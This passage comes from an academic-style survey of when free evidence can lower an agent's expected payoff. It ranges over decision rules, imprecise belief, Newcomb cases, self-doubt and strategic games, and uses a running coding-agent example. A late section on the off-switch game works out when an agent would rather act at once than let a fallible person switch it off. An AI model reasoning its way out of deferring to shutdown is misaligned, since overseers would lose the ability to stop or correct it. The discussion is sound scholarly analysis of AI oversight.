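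Buchak had suggested that avoiding evidence might serve an agent's practical goals and still be a failing in the agent as an inquirer. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this compromise fails. Suppose an agent cares only about the accuracy of its beliefs. It is 0.65 sure of a claim, and some free evidence will move it to 0.7 or 0.6 with equal probability. It scores accuracy by a measure that penalizes distance from the truth. The measure must suit the agent's risk function, so that the agent doesn't regard some other degree of belief as a better bet than its own. With the risk-averse function r(p) = p² and the measure Campbell-Moore and Salow offer for it, keeping the present belief has a risk-weighted value of −0.455 and getting the evidence has −0.470, so the agent should avoid the evidence. The philosopher Graham Oddie had proved that free evidence never lowers expected accuracy for an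 agent without this aversion to risk. A defender of the compromise could reject the argument's requirement that agents with different attitudes to risk measure accuracy differently.

Anyone who counts these refusals against Buchak's rule has to call the Allais preferences irrational too, although many people have them and can give a sensible reason for them. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak reports that Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs hold that only expected-utility maximizers are rational, and that Briggs also argues that users of Buchak's rule lose a valuable tool for simplifying decisions. Buchak rejects both arguments. Her defenders have to accept that Mary would pay a little to keep a report closed even though she would read it correctly. If Wakker is right, no one who chooses sophisticatedly can keep the Allais preferences and avoid refusals of this kind. The case for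 Buchak's rule therefore depends on whether caution about the worst outcome is reasonable. The rule's occasional preference for ignorance can't settle that, because it follows from the same feature that makes the rule attractive.

### Belief as a set of probabilities

Expected utility theory also requires the agent to have a definite probability for everything that matters to its choice. An agent with very little information may have no good reason to pick one number, so some philosophers represent its beliefs by a set of probability functions and call such beliefs *imprecise*.

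Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show what can then go wrong. Two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent doesn't know how the colors are divided between the urns. A fair coin picks an urn, and a marble is drawn from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. Before the draw, every probability function in the agent's set gives black a probability of exactly 0.5, because any surplus of black in one urn is matched by an equal shortage in the other. The bet's expected payoff is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the agent should take it.

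Suppose the agent can first learn which urn the coin picked. If it learns that the urn is X, its probability for black spreads from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1, because X is all black according to some functions in its set, all white according to others, and mixed according to the rest. The value of the bet spreads from 1 to anything between −1 and 3. Philosophers call this *dilation*. The same happens if the urn is Y, so the agent knows beforehand that dilation will occur.

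Whether dilation does harm depends on the agent's decision rule. One rule, *gamma-maximin*, selects the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest. After learning the urn, the bet could be worth as little as −1 and not betting is worth 0, so the agent won't bet. Looking therefore leaves it with 0 instead of 1, and it would pay up to 1 not to be told.

The coding agent could be in the same position. Suppose its test prints 0 or 1, and the agent doesn't know which means a pass. It is 0.8 sure that its program is right, but its set includes one probability function on which 0 certainly means a pass and another on which 1 certainly does. After either printout, the program is right according to one of these functions and faulty according to the other. "Done" could then be worth as little as −20, so an agent that follows gamma-maximin reports "not confirmed". It would give up as much as 4 in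 expected payoff to avoid seeing the printout. An agent with a single probability function that gives each reading of the printout an equal chance would still be 0.8 sure after seeing it, and would report "done" as before.

Good's theorem doesn't protect the first agent because no single function in the agent's set determines the later choice. Bradley and Steele imagine the set as a committee, with one member for each function. Each member has precise probabilities, so Good's theorem applies to each of them. Mrs. Black, who thinks that all the black marbles are in X, expects 1.5 from learning the urn if she can choose how to bet afterwards, because she would bet on X and not on Y. Mr. White, who thinks they are all in Y, also expects 1.5 if he can choose, because he would do the reverse. The vote to learn the urn would be unanimous if each member expected to make the later choice alone. But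 the committee will make it, and Mrs. Black knows that the committee will refuse to bet on either urn, which she values at 0.

Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, under which the committee rejects an option only if every member agrees that some other option is better. After learning the urn, the committee may either bet or not. By Mrs. Black's probabilities, looking is worth 1.5 if the committee bets only on X, 1 if it bets on both urns, 0 if it bets on neither, and −0.5 if it bets only on Y. Not looking is worth 1, or a little less if the committee has to pay to avoid looking. Neither option is clearly better by her probabilities, so the committee may look or may pay not to.

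They then prove that this rule never *requires* anyone to avoid free evidence. Take any member of the committee. Whatever the evidence shows, the committee is allowed to choose that member's favourite act, since the members can't all agree that something else is better. So if the committee looks at the evidence, it might always do what this member would do. By Good's theorem, this is worth at least as much to the member as not looking. No member can therefore be certain that looking is worse, so the committee can't reject looking.

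Bradley and Steele argue that no theory of imprecise belief can do better than this. Such a theory has to give up either independence or the requirement that an agent can rank any two options. A theory that gives up independence, as gamma-maximin does, will sometimes require the agent to pay to avoid free evidence, for the reason given in the previous section on Buchak's rule. A theory that gives up complete ranking will allow this but not require it. Bradley and Steele choose to give up complete ranking, and they weaken the principle that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational to the principle that it must never be the only acceptable option.

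This makes it reasonable to defend imprecise belief, but problems remain. The permissive rule still allows an agent to pay to avoid seeing something that it could apparently just ignore, and it gives no advice about whether to bet once the agent knows the urn. Someone who finds these problems unacceptable can insist on precise probabilities, but must then give an exact probability that, say, urn X holds seven black marbles, with no information about how anyone filled it. Bradley and Steele call rejecting imprecise belief a last resort. Gamma-maximin has the most serious problem, because it is hard to see why an agent should pay 1 to avoid hearing the word "X". A defender can reply that the agent can't ignore the word after hearing it, but that seems to be a weakness in the agent rather than a reason to stay ignorant.

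### Infinitely many possibilities

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld raise another exception, in which the agent has a single probability function, but its probabilities don't add up correctly over infinitely many possibilities. Suppose someone has picked a positive whole number, and an agent regards every number as equally likely. Each number must then have probability 0, because any larger probability would add up to more than 1 over enough numbers. Yet the probability that some number was picked is 1. These probabilities are *finitely additive*, since they add up correctly over any finite list, but not *countably additive*, since they don't add up over the infinite list. Statisticians run into the same difficulty when they use an *improper prior*, which spreads equal weight over an unlimited range, so the total weight is infinite instead of 1.

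A simple example shows how this breaks the proof. A red and a blue envelope each contain a number picked in this way. The agent can take a bet that wins 1 if the blue number is larger and loses 2 if it isn't. It has no reason to favour either envelope, so it gives the blue number a probability of one half of being larger. The bet is worth −0.5, and the agent declines it. Now suppose the agent may open the red envelope first. Whatever number it finds, only finitely many numbers are no larger than that one and infinitely many are larger, so it will become certain that the blue number is larger and will take the bet.

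The agent can foresee this. By its present probabilities, opening the envelope leads to a bet worth −0.5, so it should leave the envelope closed. The second line of Good's proof fails because the agent's present probability of one half isn't an average of its possible future probabilities, which are all 1.

Skyrms assumes countable additivity because an agent without it can be certain to lose money on an infinite series of bets, each of which it considers fair. In this example, the agent thinks $0 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the red number is 17, and for a similar ticket on every other number. If it gives away all the tickets, it is certain to lose $1. The drawback of requiring countable additivity is that no one may treat all whole numbers as equally likely, however little they know. This seems a smaller drawback than those of the other two sections' answers, since an agent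 that has to report on a program rarely needs to treat infinitely many possibilities as equally likely.

### Choosing by what the choice indicates

The third group keeps ordinary probabilities and averages but calculates them differently. In *evidential decision theory*, whose best-known version is Richard Jeffrey's, the value of an act is the average payoff the agent would expect on learning that it had performed the act. The agent's choice therefore counts as evidence about the state of the world, even when it does not influence that state.

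Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows how this can matter. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already studied the chooser and put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that the chooser would take it alone. Suppose the predictor is right nine times in ten, whichever choice people make.

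An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box. Given that choice, the million is there with probability 0.9, so the choice is worth $900,000. Taking both boxes is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. A *causal decision theorist* objects that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and that the choice cannot change that. If p is the probability that the million is there, the opaque box alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

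Skyrms then has the predictor offer a free look inside the opaque box before the choice, with a warning that the predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. Someone who has seen what is in the box learns nothing more about its contents from her own choice, so she will take both boxes, which pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. An evidential decision theorist knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes. That is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so she values looking at $101,000, compared with $900,000 for refusing to look and taking one box. By her theory, she should be willing to pay nearly $800,000 to avoid looking, even though looking can't change what is in the box.

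A causal decision theorist has no such reason to refuse. She will take both boxes whether or not she looks, so looking neither helps nor harms her. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem holds in causal decision theory generally, given his two conditions for free evidence. The theorem still requires act-state independence, so a causal decision theorist may refuse to look in Schwarz's window case.

Some evidential decision theorists have tried to avoid recommending one box in Newcomb's problem. Jeffrey and Ellery Eells suggested that a rational choice must still look best once the chooser has taken into account that she is about to make it. Someone about to take one box already has the evidence that her choice provides, so she might see that taking both would pay $1,000 more. Skyrms replies that taking her own likely choice into account is a way of gathering free evidence. The proposal assumes that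 she will accept this evidence, but an evidential decision theorist may have reason to refuse it, because she may expect it to lead her to take both boxes.

Skyrms argues that causal decision theory can also recommend refusing evidence of this kind. In his example, a demon has predicted which of two boxes the chooser will take and put money in the other, $1,000 if it is box A and $1,100 if it is box B. As the chooser leans towards B, she becomes more confident that the money is in A, and as she leans towards A, she becomes more confident that it is in B. If she keeps updating on her own inclinations, she may never choose, so causal decision theory can recommend choosing at once. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which doesn't cover an agent that never chooses.

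Critics of evidential decision theory can object that the chooser refuses to look even though she knows what she would do after seeing a full box or an empty one, and thinks both choices correct. But if they adopt causal decision theory in response, they must accept that they will usually leave with $1,000 while people who take one box usually leave with $1,000,000. Defenders of evidential decision theory can use this to argue that refusing to look is sensible, since people who look and then take both boxes also tend to find the opaque box empty. But these defenders must then treat their own later choice as something to prevent, even though they will make it with full information and by their own theory. An evidential decision theorist who could bind herself to take one box whatever she saw would have no reason to refuse to look, just as Mary could read the report if she could bind herself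 to choose Andy.

Ahmed and Salow argue instead that the theorem may be false, and that the right advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. On their view, looking is rational only when it is a way of doing that. In the version with the free look, the chooser takes both boxes whatever she sees, so looking wouldn't make her act depend on what is in the box, and their advice gives her no reason to look. Their advice also preserves the appeal of Good's theorem in ordinary cases. A coding agent that runs a reliable test makes its report depend on whether the program works. Both evidential and causal decision theorists would tell it to run the test, as long as its choice of report gives no further evidence about the program.

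## When looking can be expected to mislead

Mary refuses to wait for the investigators' report because her decision rule gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and Bradley and Steele's committee refuses because it has no single set of probabilities. The agents in this section maximize expected utility with one probability function, but some of them still have reason not to look, because the possible findings overlap or because they aren't certain they will draw the right conclusion from what they find. Good's theorem also describes only what an agent expects by its own probabilities, and other people may expect something different.

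### The unmarked clock

Ahmed and Salow borrow an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. A clock has no numerals and a single hand, which points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand is to within one position. If the hand is at 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

Before she looks, someone offers her two bets at 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the hand is on an odd number, and the other pays $1 if it is on an even number. She thinks all 60 positions are equally likely, so each bet is worth 50 cents to her and she buys neither. The table gives two examples of what happens if she looks first.

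| Hand is at | Positions left open | Probability of even | Bet she buys | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 51, 52, 53 | 1/3 | Odd | Loses 60 cents |
| 53 | 52, 53, 54 | 2/3 | Even | Loses 60 cents |

An even position always has two odd neighbours, and vice versa, so the glance makes the wrong bet look good wherever the hand is. She can work this out before she looks, and she keeps her 60 cents by not looking.

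It seems that she could correct the mistake. A glance leaves open 52, 53 and 54 only when the hand is at 53, so she could conclude that the number is odd. Ahmed and Salow answer that she doesn't know exactly which positions the glance leaves open. When the hand is at 53, she can't rule out that it is at 52, and at 52 the glance would have left open 51, 52 and 53. If she knew which positions were left open, she could work out the hand's exact position from a quick glance, which is hard to believe.

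Good's proof fails here because the findings don't form a partition. "52, 53 or 54" and "51, 52 or 53" are both true when the hand is at 52. Each of the 60 possible findings has a probability of 3/60, so their probabilities sum to 3 instead of 1, and the second line of the proof fails. Skyrms's condition M fails too. After looking, her probability for "odd" will be 1/3 or 2/3 with equal chance, which averages to the 1/2 she has now. But it will be 2/3 only when the hand is on an even number, and 1/3 only when it is on an odd number, so she will always favor the wrong answer.

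### Three objections to the clock

An obvious objection is that people always know what their evidence is, so Ahmed and Salow must have described the glance wrongly. They reply that this claim and their description are both natural, but conflict. They don't try to settle the conflict. They think it is enough that the theorem, supposedly too obvious to doubt, depends on a disputed claim about perception. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorem is a platitude, but it leaves open whether anyone is ever in the situation they describe.

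A weaker version of the objection is that even if she can't identify her evidence, she might notice which bet she wants and buy the other one. Ahmed and Salow change the example to rule this out. Suppose she sees the hand for slightly longer when it is on an odd number. The extra time is long enough for her to read the hand's exact position but too short for her to notice. After looking, she will be either certain that the number is odd or two-thirds sure of it. She will want the odd bet in both cases, so she learns nothing from wanting it. Before looking, she expects to win 40 cents half the time and lose 60 cents the other half, for an average loss of 10 cents.

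A different worry is that evidence can't guide people who don't know what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply with a story about a dog belonging to the Greek philosopher Chrysippus. The dog came to three paths, smelled that its quarry had not taken two of them, and ran down the third. It acted sensibly on its belief, though it presumably didn't know it had beliefs.

The most serious objection is that, after a glance, people probably think the middle position is more likely than its neighbours. If she gives 0.8 to the true position and 0.1 to each neighbour, she will buy the winning bet, and looking gains her 40 cents. The example works only if each neighbour gets more than 0.25. Ahmed and Salow point out that this could happen to someone who has often guessed the position at a glance, and who is right one time in three and never off by more than one. That pattern of error is possible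 but odd, because three positions are almost equally likely and the rest have no chance at all. With a sharper glance, looking is worthwhile even though the findings still overlap, so overlap alone doesn't make looking harmful.

### A weaker principle

Ahmed and Salow replace the theorem with *Conditionality*, their advice that an agent make her act depend on the answer to a question whenever she can do so freely. Suppose someone can bet on heads or tails, and can also make the bet depend on whether it rains. She then has four plans: heads either way, tails either way, heads if it rains and tails if it doesn't, or the reverse. The two plans that ignore the rain are the bets she already had, so having the other two as well can't make her do worse by her own present standards.

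Likewise, the coding agent doesn't have to read the test result to carry out its four plans for using the test. It could write a script that files "done" if the test passes and "not confirmed" if it fails.

Conditionality requires only that the agent can rank its plans consistently, so it holds for Mary as well as for an expected-utility maximizer. To derive Good's theorem from it, we must also assume that looking always gives the complete answer to some question, and that an agent who learns the answer will choose as it would have planned. The first assumption fails in the clock case and the second in Mary's. Conditionality is much harder to doubt than Good's theorem, but less useful. The person in front of the clock would gladly let a machine read the hand and place the right bet, but Conditionality doesn't tell her whether to glance at the hand herself.

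### Inquiries that can only raise confidence

Critics can reject the clock example by denying that a glance leaves people unsure what they have learned. Das gives an example in *The Value of Biased Information* that avoids this objection. He assumes that people update by Bayes' rule and that their evidence can include facts about the world, such as "the wall is red", as well as facts about how things look.

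Someone is about to look at and smell a wall. She is 0.99 sure that it is red and made of sandalwood. She thinks there is a 0.005 probability that it is white sandalwood under a red light, and a 0.005 probability that it is red but made of ordinary wood smeared with sandalwood perfume. She knows that both tricks can't be present. If her senses work normally, she learns the colour and the material. If one sense is fooled, she learns nothing from that sense and doesn't notice.

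If the wall is red sandalwood, she learns both facts and becomes certain. If it is white sandalwood, she learns only that it is sandalwood, which rules out the perfume and raises her probability for red sandalwood to 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. If it is ordinary wood, she learns only that it is red, which rules out the light and raises her probability by the same amount. Das calls such an inquiry *biased* because she knows in advance that she will become more confident that the wall is red sandalwood, whatever it is made of.

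Suppose she must choose between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood and a sure payment of 0.9925. The bet is currently worth 0.99 to her, so she should take the sure payment. After inspecting the wall, she will be at least 0.995 confident that it is red sandalwood and will take the bet. That choice is worse by her current probabilities, so she should choose before inspecting the wall. Das proves that whenever a way of updating is guaranteed to raise someone's confidence in a claim, there is some choice she should make before looking.

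A defender of Good's theorem can say that the agent's evidence is only that the wall looks red and smells of sandalwood. It would look and smell that way in all three cases, so she should stay at 0.99 and take the sure payment, and the inspection does no harm. This is sensible advice, but it commits the defender to saying that seeing a red wall in good light never gives anyone the fact that it is red as evidence.

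The coding agent faces a version of this choice whenever it reads a log. Suppose it is only 0.6 sure that its program is right, so reporting "done" has an expected payoff of −2 and it should report "not confirmed". Its test script prints "all tests passed" whether or not the program is right, because the script never runs the part the agent is unsure about. If the agent takes this line to mean that the program works, it will report "done" and can expect to lose 2. If it recognizes that the script would have printed the line either way, it will stay at 0.6, report "not confirmed", and lose nothing.

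### Doubting one's own updating

An agent that always updates by Bayes' rule might still doubt that it will do so next time, in which case the premise that it is certain it will update this way fails. Neth gives several reasons why a rational agent should have some doubt. Whether someone will update correctly tomorrow is a fact about the world, like whether she will have a stroke tonight, and her evidence doesn't make her certain of it. Psychologists have also found that people often misjudge evidence, and she has reason to think she is like other people. Neth adds that AI agents can malfunction too.

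In Neth's first example, Ann knows that someone will flip a fair coin twice. She can bet on the second flip, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or she can decline. By her present probabilities the bet has an expected value of −50 cents, so she should decline. She may look at the first flip before choosing, and if she updates correctly, it will not change her choice. But she gives a probability of ε to committing the gambler's fallacy, in which case seeing heads would make her 0.9 sure that the second flip will be tails, and seeing tails would make her 0.9 sure of heads. Either way, she would then bet. Looking therefore has an expected value of −ε/2 dollars, so she should refuse to look for any positive ε, however small.

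Since the first flip was useless to Ann anyway, Neth gives a second example in which it is useful. The coin now has an unknown bias, and a first flip of heads should raise her probability of heads on the second flip to 2/3. She can decline to bet, take a small bet that wins or loses $1, or take a large one that wins $2 or loses $10. If she updates correctly, she will take the small bet, which is then worth 33 cents. But she gives a probability of ε to overweighting the first flip and taking the large bet, which is worth −$2 at the correct probability of 2/3. Looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative when ε is above 1/7. (In Neth's version, the overconfident Ann is 0.9 sure. At exactly 0.9 the two bets tie, so the example needs her to be slightly more confident than that.)

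The coding agent might also misjudge a test in the opposite direction, by explaining away a failure. Suppose again that it is 0.6 sure of its program, and that it has a test that fails two in five faulty programs and one in ten right ones. A pass would raise its probability to about 0.69, enough to report "done", and a failure would lower it. If the agent uses the result correctly, its expected payoff is 0.54 × 10 − 0.24 × 20 = 0.6, compared with 0 for reporting "not confirmed" without testing. Now suppose the agent thinks there is a probability ε that it would blame any failure on a server timeout. In that case it would report "done" whatever the result, which has an expected payoff of −2. Testing is therefore worth 0.6 − 2.6ε, so the agent should skip the test if ε is above about 0.23.

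Neth proves that if an agent has any doubt that it will update by Bayes' rule, there is some choice in which it should refuse free evidence. He also proves that such doubt never makes evidence more valuable than Good's formula implies. Both results assume that the agent's mistakes aren't linked to which act is actually best. An agent that departed from Bayes' rule because it had a reliable hunch about the truth could gain by doing so.

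These results don't show how often refusing evidence is right. The proof constructs a choice to fit the particular mistake, and in an ordinary choice a small doubt usually makes little difference. For the coding agent with the reliable test, for example, testing stayed worthwhile unless the chance of reading the result backwards was more than one in three.

Critics often object to rules like Buchak's because people who follow them sometimes refuse free evidence. Neth thinks his argument weakens this objection. If expected-utility maximizers sometimes refuse free evidence too, critics can't reject another rule on that ground alone. He is right, but the refusals have different causes. Ann would look if she could be sure of not making a mistake, whereas Mary would refuse the report even if she were certain to read it correctly.

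Neth also uses his argument to explain some ordinary behaviour. People avoid checking their investments every day because they expect to overreact to small changes, and teachers mark papers without names because they expect a student's past grades to influence them too much. He admits that he can't rule out other explanations, such as the stress of bad news.

### Whose expectation

An onlooker whose probabilities differ from an agent's can expect the agent to do worse by looking, even when the agent is right to expect a gain given its own probabilities. Neth notes that Good's argument doesn't apply when one person decides whether another should learn something before choosing, and he traces this point to a 1974 paper by Good.

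The coding agent's flaky test fails one correct program in ten. By the agent's probabilities, running the test raises its expected payoff from 4 to 7.2. A developer who knows the program well is 0.99 sure that it is correct. By her probabilities, the agent's expected payoff is 9.7 if it reports "done" at once and 8.91 if it tests first, because it will withhold a correct "done" after every false alarm. She would therefore prefer that the agent not run the test. If she were filing the report herself, running the test would not lower her expected payoff, because after a failure she would still be about 0.91 sure and would report "done" anyway.

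Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern compare the agent's expectations with the truth instead of with another person's beliefs. In *When Ignorance Is Bliss*, a doctor has to decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis. She knows how common each disease is among her patients, and she learns where this patient lives, but she doesn't know how the diseases are distributed between neighbourhoods.

A statistician might deal with this gap by using a *noninformative prior*, which here means treating every possible link between neighbourhood and disease as equally likely. Statisticians often choose such priors because they are easy to calculate with, and few people would claim to believe them. Suppose that 45% of the doctor's patients have tuberculosis and that there are two neighbourhoods, north and south. Under this prior, before she has seen any cases, she should ignore the address and diagnose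 flu. Then she sees one patient from the north who has tuberculosis, and the next patient is also from the north. If p is the overall rate of tuberculosis, the new patient's probability of having it is 4p/(p + 3), which is about 0.52 here, so a single earlier case changes her diagnosis to tuberculosis.

If neighbourhoods have nothing to do with the disease, the doctor has raised her chance of error from 0.45 to 0.55. A doctor who ignores addresses will be wrong about 45% of her patients, whatever the link between neighbourhood and disease.

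This doesn't contradict Good's theorem. Under the noninformative prior, a diagnosis of tuberculosis is more likely to be right, and the theorem's guarantee applies only by that standard. Grünwald and Halpern argue that a guarantee means little if it depends on a prior that nobody believes. Their own standard is also debatable, because they rank methods by how well each does in its own worst case. This favours ignoring the evidence, and they acknowledge that other standards are possible. They also find that the advantage of ignoring the evidence fades with more data. The Bayesian doctor then does almost as well in the worst case as the one who ignores addresses, and much better in most other cases.

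### How language models use what they find

Neth's case for self-doubt relies on studies of people. Two studies from 2026 give similar reasons to doubt that language models update as the theorem assumes.

*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tests whether models can tell when the source of their rewards has become unreliable. In its game, a player repeatedly chooses between two options, and a scorekeeper reports whether each choice gave a point. The reports are accurate for four rounds. After that, the options may have swapped values, the scorekeeper may have started reporting the opposite of every result, both may have happened, or neither. A swap with an honest scorekeeper produces the same reports as no swap with a lying one, so seeing more reports won't help the player tell them apart.

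The prompt then adds one verified record, showing the true result of one round beside the scorekeeper's report of it. If the two match, the scorekeeper is honest, and if they don't, it is lying. An agent that updated by Bayes' rule would become certain either way. Nik Khah gave 64 versions of the game, each in four wordings, to two Qwen models and a Llama model. Each model had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning.

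The models identified a lying scorekeeper 93% to 100% of the time but were much worse at recognizing an honest one. When nothing had changed, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model labeled the honest scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so 26% of the time. When the options had swapped values, these rates were 58% and 48%. A smaller Qwen model made this mistake less often, 16% of the time when nothing had changed and 24% when the options had swapped values.

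Nik Khah had set rules in advance for which results to trust. One was that a model should answer correctly at least 90% of the time when the prompt states the answer. Applied strictly, the rules discount the 58% and both Llama figures, so his main claim rests on the 38%. The large Qwen model answered perfectly in that situation when the prompt stated the answer, so it could understand the question but failed to draw the conclusion from the record.

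Irrelevant details also changed the verdicts. The Qwen models were 24 to 35 percentage points less accurate about an honest scorekeeper when the record concerned round 6 instead of round 5. The Llama model was 21 to 32 points less accurate when the letter standing for "honest" came later in the list of available letters.

One-sided errors like these can make a free test harmful. Suppose the coding agent has a reliable test and recognizes every failure, but mistakes 38% of passes for failures. Its expected payoff from testing is 0.8 × 0.62 × 10, or about 5, slightly more than the 4 it gets without testing. If it mistook 58% of passes, the payoff from testing would fall to about 3.4, and it should report without testing. The two tasks are different, so these figures only illustrate how large the errors have to be. The models are also older open ones, and Nik Khah notes that a model allowed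 to reason in writing might clear honest scorekeepers more often.

In the same study, models often failed to act on conclusions they had reached correctly. In a separate question, they had to say which of two new options paid, with only the scorekeeper's report as evidence. On the histories where the Qwen models had correctly said that the scorekeeper was reporting the opposite of the truth, they still followed its report more than 80% of the time.

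*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) reports on agents whose mistake was to leave evidence unused. For each task in three sets of test tasks for agents, the researchers put a complete solution where the agent would probably find it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution file in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. On AppWorld, where agents handle everyday jobs such as email and calendars, they saw a description of a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of runs but used the command in fewer than 7%.

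The agents seem to have overlooked the solution's importance, though they might instead have suspected a trap or thought that using it would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues had another model read what the agents wrote after seeing the solution and not using it. That model found no case in which an agent said the solution might be a trap, and few in which an agent said it preferred its own approach. Usually, the agents didn't mention the solution, or mentioned it and moved on. This is fairly good evidence of an oversight, though an agent's written reasoning may not include everything that influences it. The agents could use the solution when told to. Instructing one model to run the file raised its success rate on Terminal-Bench from 56% to 82%. Allowing the same model more reasoning raised the share of runs in which it used the solution from 11% to 37%.

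Ignoring evidence does less damage than misreading it. If the coding agent runs the reliable test and ignores the result, it still expects its 4 points. If it uses the result half the time, it expects 6. Agents like those in the study by Engländer and colleagues therefore gain less from looking than Good's formula predicts, but they have no reason to avoid it. An agent that misreads clean results, as Nik Khah's models did, may have a reason to avoid looking.

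### The off-switch game

Neth mentions one proposal in AI safety, the off-switch game, that depends on information never having negative value. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published this model in 2017 to show how a machine could have a reason to let people switch it off. The machine aims to do what is best for the person it works for, but is unsure whether she would want the action it is considering. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let her decide whether to switch it off. If she knows which actions are good for her and stops only the bad ones, her decision gives the machine free information.

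Suppose the machine is a coding agent that is 0.8 sure its program is correct and wants to install it on a company's servers. The payoffs are the same as in the report example, with installing in place of reporting "done" and being switched off in place of "not confirmed". Installing at once has an expected payoff of 4. Waiting for the person to decide has an expected payoff of 8, because the person will let a correct program through and stop a faulty one. The agent therefore has the same reason to wait as it had to test.

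The person may make mistakes, however. If she makes the wrong decision with probability q, whatever the state of the program, the effect is the same as when the agent might read its test backwards. Waiting is then worse than acting at once when q is above 1/3. Good's theorem covers an unreliable test because the agent can ignore the result, but it doesn't cover this case because the agent has handed over the decision and can't take it back.

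The more confident the agent is, the more accurate the person has to be for waiting to be worthwhile. If the agent is 0.99 sure that its program is right, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1q, so it will not wait for anyone who is wrong more than about one time in fifty. An overconfident agent would reason the same way, even though it most needs a person to stop it.

An agent's doubt about its own updating is a bigger problem when it has to interpret the person's answer and then act on it. A message saying "looks fine, but hold off until Monday" gives it more chances to go wrong than a switch does. By Neth's theorem, for an agent with any such doubt, there is some choice in which it would rather not hear the answer. Uncertainty about what people want is therefore not enough to make a machine defer in every case. The machine would also have to be certain that it will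 understand their answers, and Neth argues that no rational agent should be certain of this.

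## When others react to what you know

In the off-switch game, the machine and the person want the same thing. Most people an agent deals with have their own aims, and they may act differently once they know what it has found out. Economists and game theorists use this to explain how information can hurt an agent that maximizes expected utility and never misreads a result.

### A player who earns less by knowing more

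*Solution for Problem set 3*, a set of worked answers on the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein's website, includes a small example. Rita picks a row and Carl picks a column, at the same time. The game is in one of two equally likely states, and Rita knows which. The table gives the payoffs in state 1, Rita's first. In state 2, the middle and right columns swap payoffs. (The original leaves the small payoffs as multiples of a number ε below 1/2, which is 0.1 here.)

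| State 1 | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| Down | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

Suppose Carl doesn't know the state. If Rita picks down, the left column pays him 2. The middle and right columns each pay him 3 in one state and 0 in the other, for an average of 1.5, so he picks left. If Carl picks left, Rita gets 2 from down and 1 from up, so she picks down. Neither can gain by changing their own choice alone, which makes this a *Nash equilibrium*. It is the game's only one, and each player gets 2.

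Now suppose Carl learns the state and Rita knows that he has. In state 1, the right column is best for him whichever row she chooses. Rita can work this out, and since down would then give her 0, she chooses up and gets 1, while Carl gets 0.3. The same happens in state 2 with the middle column, so learning the state lowers his payoff by 1.7.

Someone choosing alone could ignore the information, but ignoring it would help Carl only if Rita believed he was doing so. If she did and picked down, he would do better to break his word and take 3. The website Game Theory 101 explains that a player's ignorance can make a cooperative strategy credible, and that private information can destroy that credibility.

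Because of this, an informed outsider can have power over a game without playing in it. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (1990) calls such a person a "maven" and analyses which outcomes the maven can bring about by passing on information. A maven who told Carl the state in front of Rita would lower her payoff by 1 and his by 1.7, so together they should be willing to pay up to 2.7 for the maven's silence.

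Knowing less can also make it easier to trade. Rasmusen (2009) notes in his lecture slides on game theory that others will deal with a poorly informed person because they don't fear what he knows. In another problem on Rubinstein's website, two people each hold a prize, know what their own prize is worth, and can swap if both agree. The person with the most valuable prize that anyone would offer can't get a better one in return and will usually get a worse one, so he shouldn't offer it. The same reasoning then applies to the next most valuable prize, and so on, until only the smallest prizes can change hands. If neither person had looked at their prize, neither would have had a reason to refuse.

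### Why the theorem survives

Carl's payoff depends on Rita's row as well as on whether the game is in state 1 or state 2, so her row is one of the facts he is uncertain about. Good's proof assumes that each such fact has the same probability whether or not the agent looks. This assumption, called act-state independence, fails here because Rita picks down if Carl hasn't looked and up if he has. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* makes the same point about business rivals: an experiment on nature may also change what competitors do, so states and actions may no longer be independent.

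One could instead leave Rita's row out of the description and treat state 1 and state 2 as the only states. Then the left column in state 1 gives Carl a payoff of 2 if he hasn't looked and 0.2 if he has, so looking fails Skyrms's test for free evidence. On either description, one of the theorem's premises is false.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists harmful responses by other people and act-state dependence as separate ways for the theorem to fail. The two seem to be the same failure once other people's responses count as part of the state. The theorem still holds for Carl if Rita's row is fixed. Learning the state would then raise his payoff from 2 to 3 if her row is down, and from 0.2 to 0.3 if it is up, so all of his loss comes from her changing rows.

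### News that arrives before the insurance contract

In the game, Rita responds to Carl personally, but people in a market can suffer from one another's knowledge without playing against anyone in particular. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, describes a community in which everyone has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year if state *a* occurs, which has probability 0.6, or 80 if state *b* occurs. People can trade claims to next year's corn. A claim to one unit in state *a* costs 0.3 units of present corn, and a claim to one unit in state *b* costs 0.5. Utility is the logarithm of the corn a person consumes, so an extra unit adds less utility for someone who already has more.

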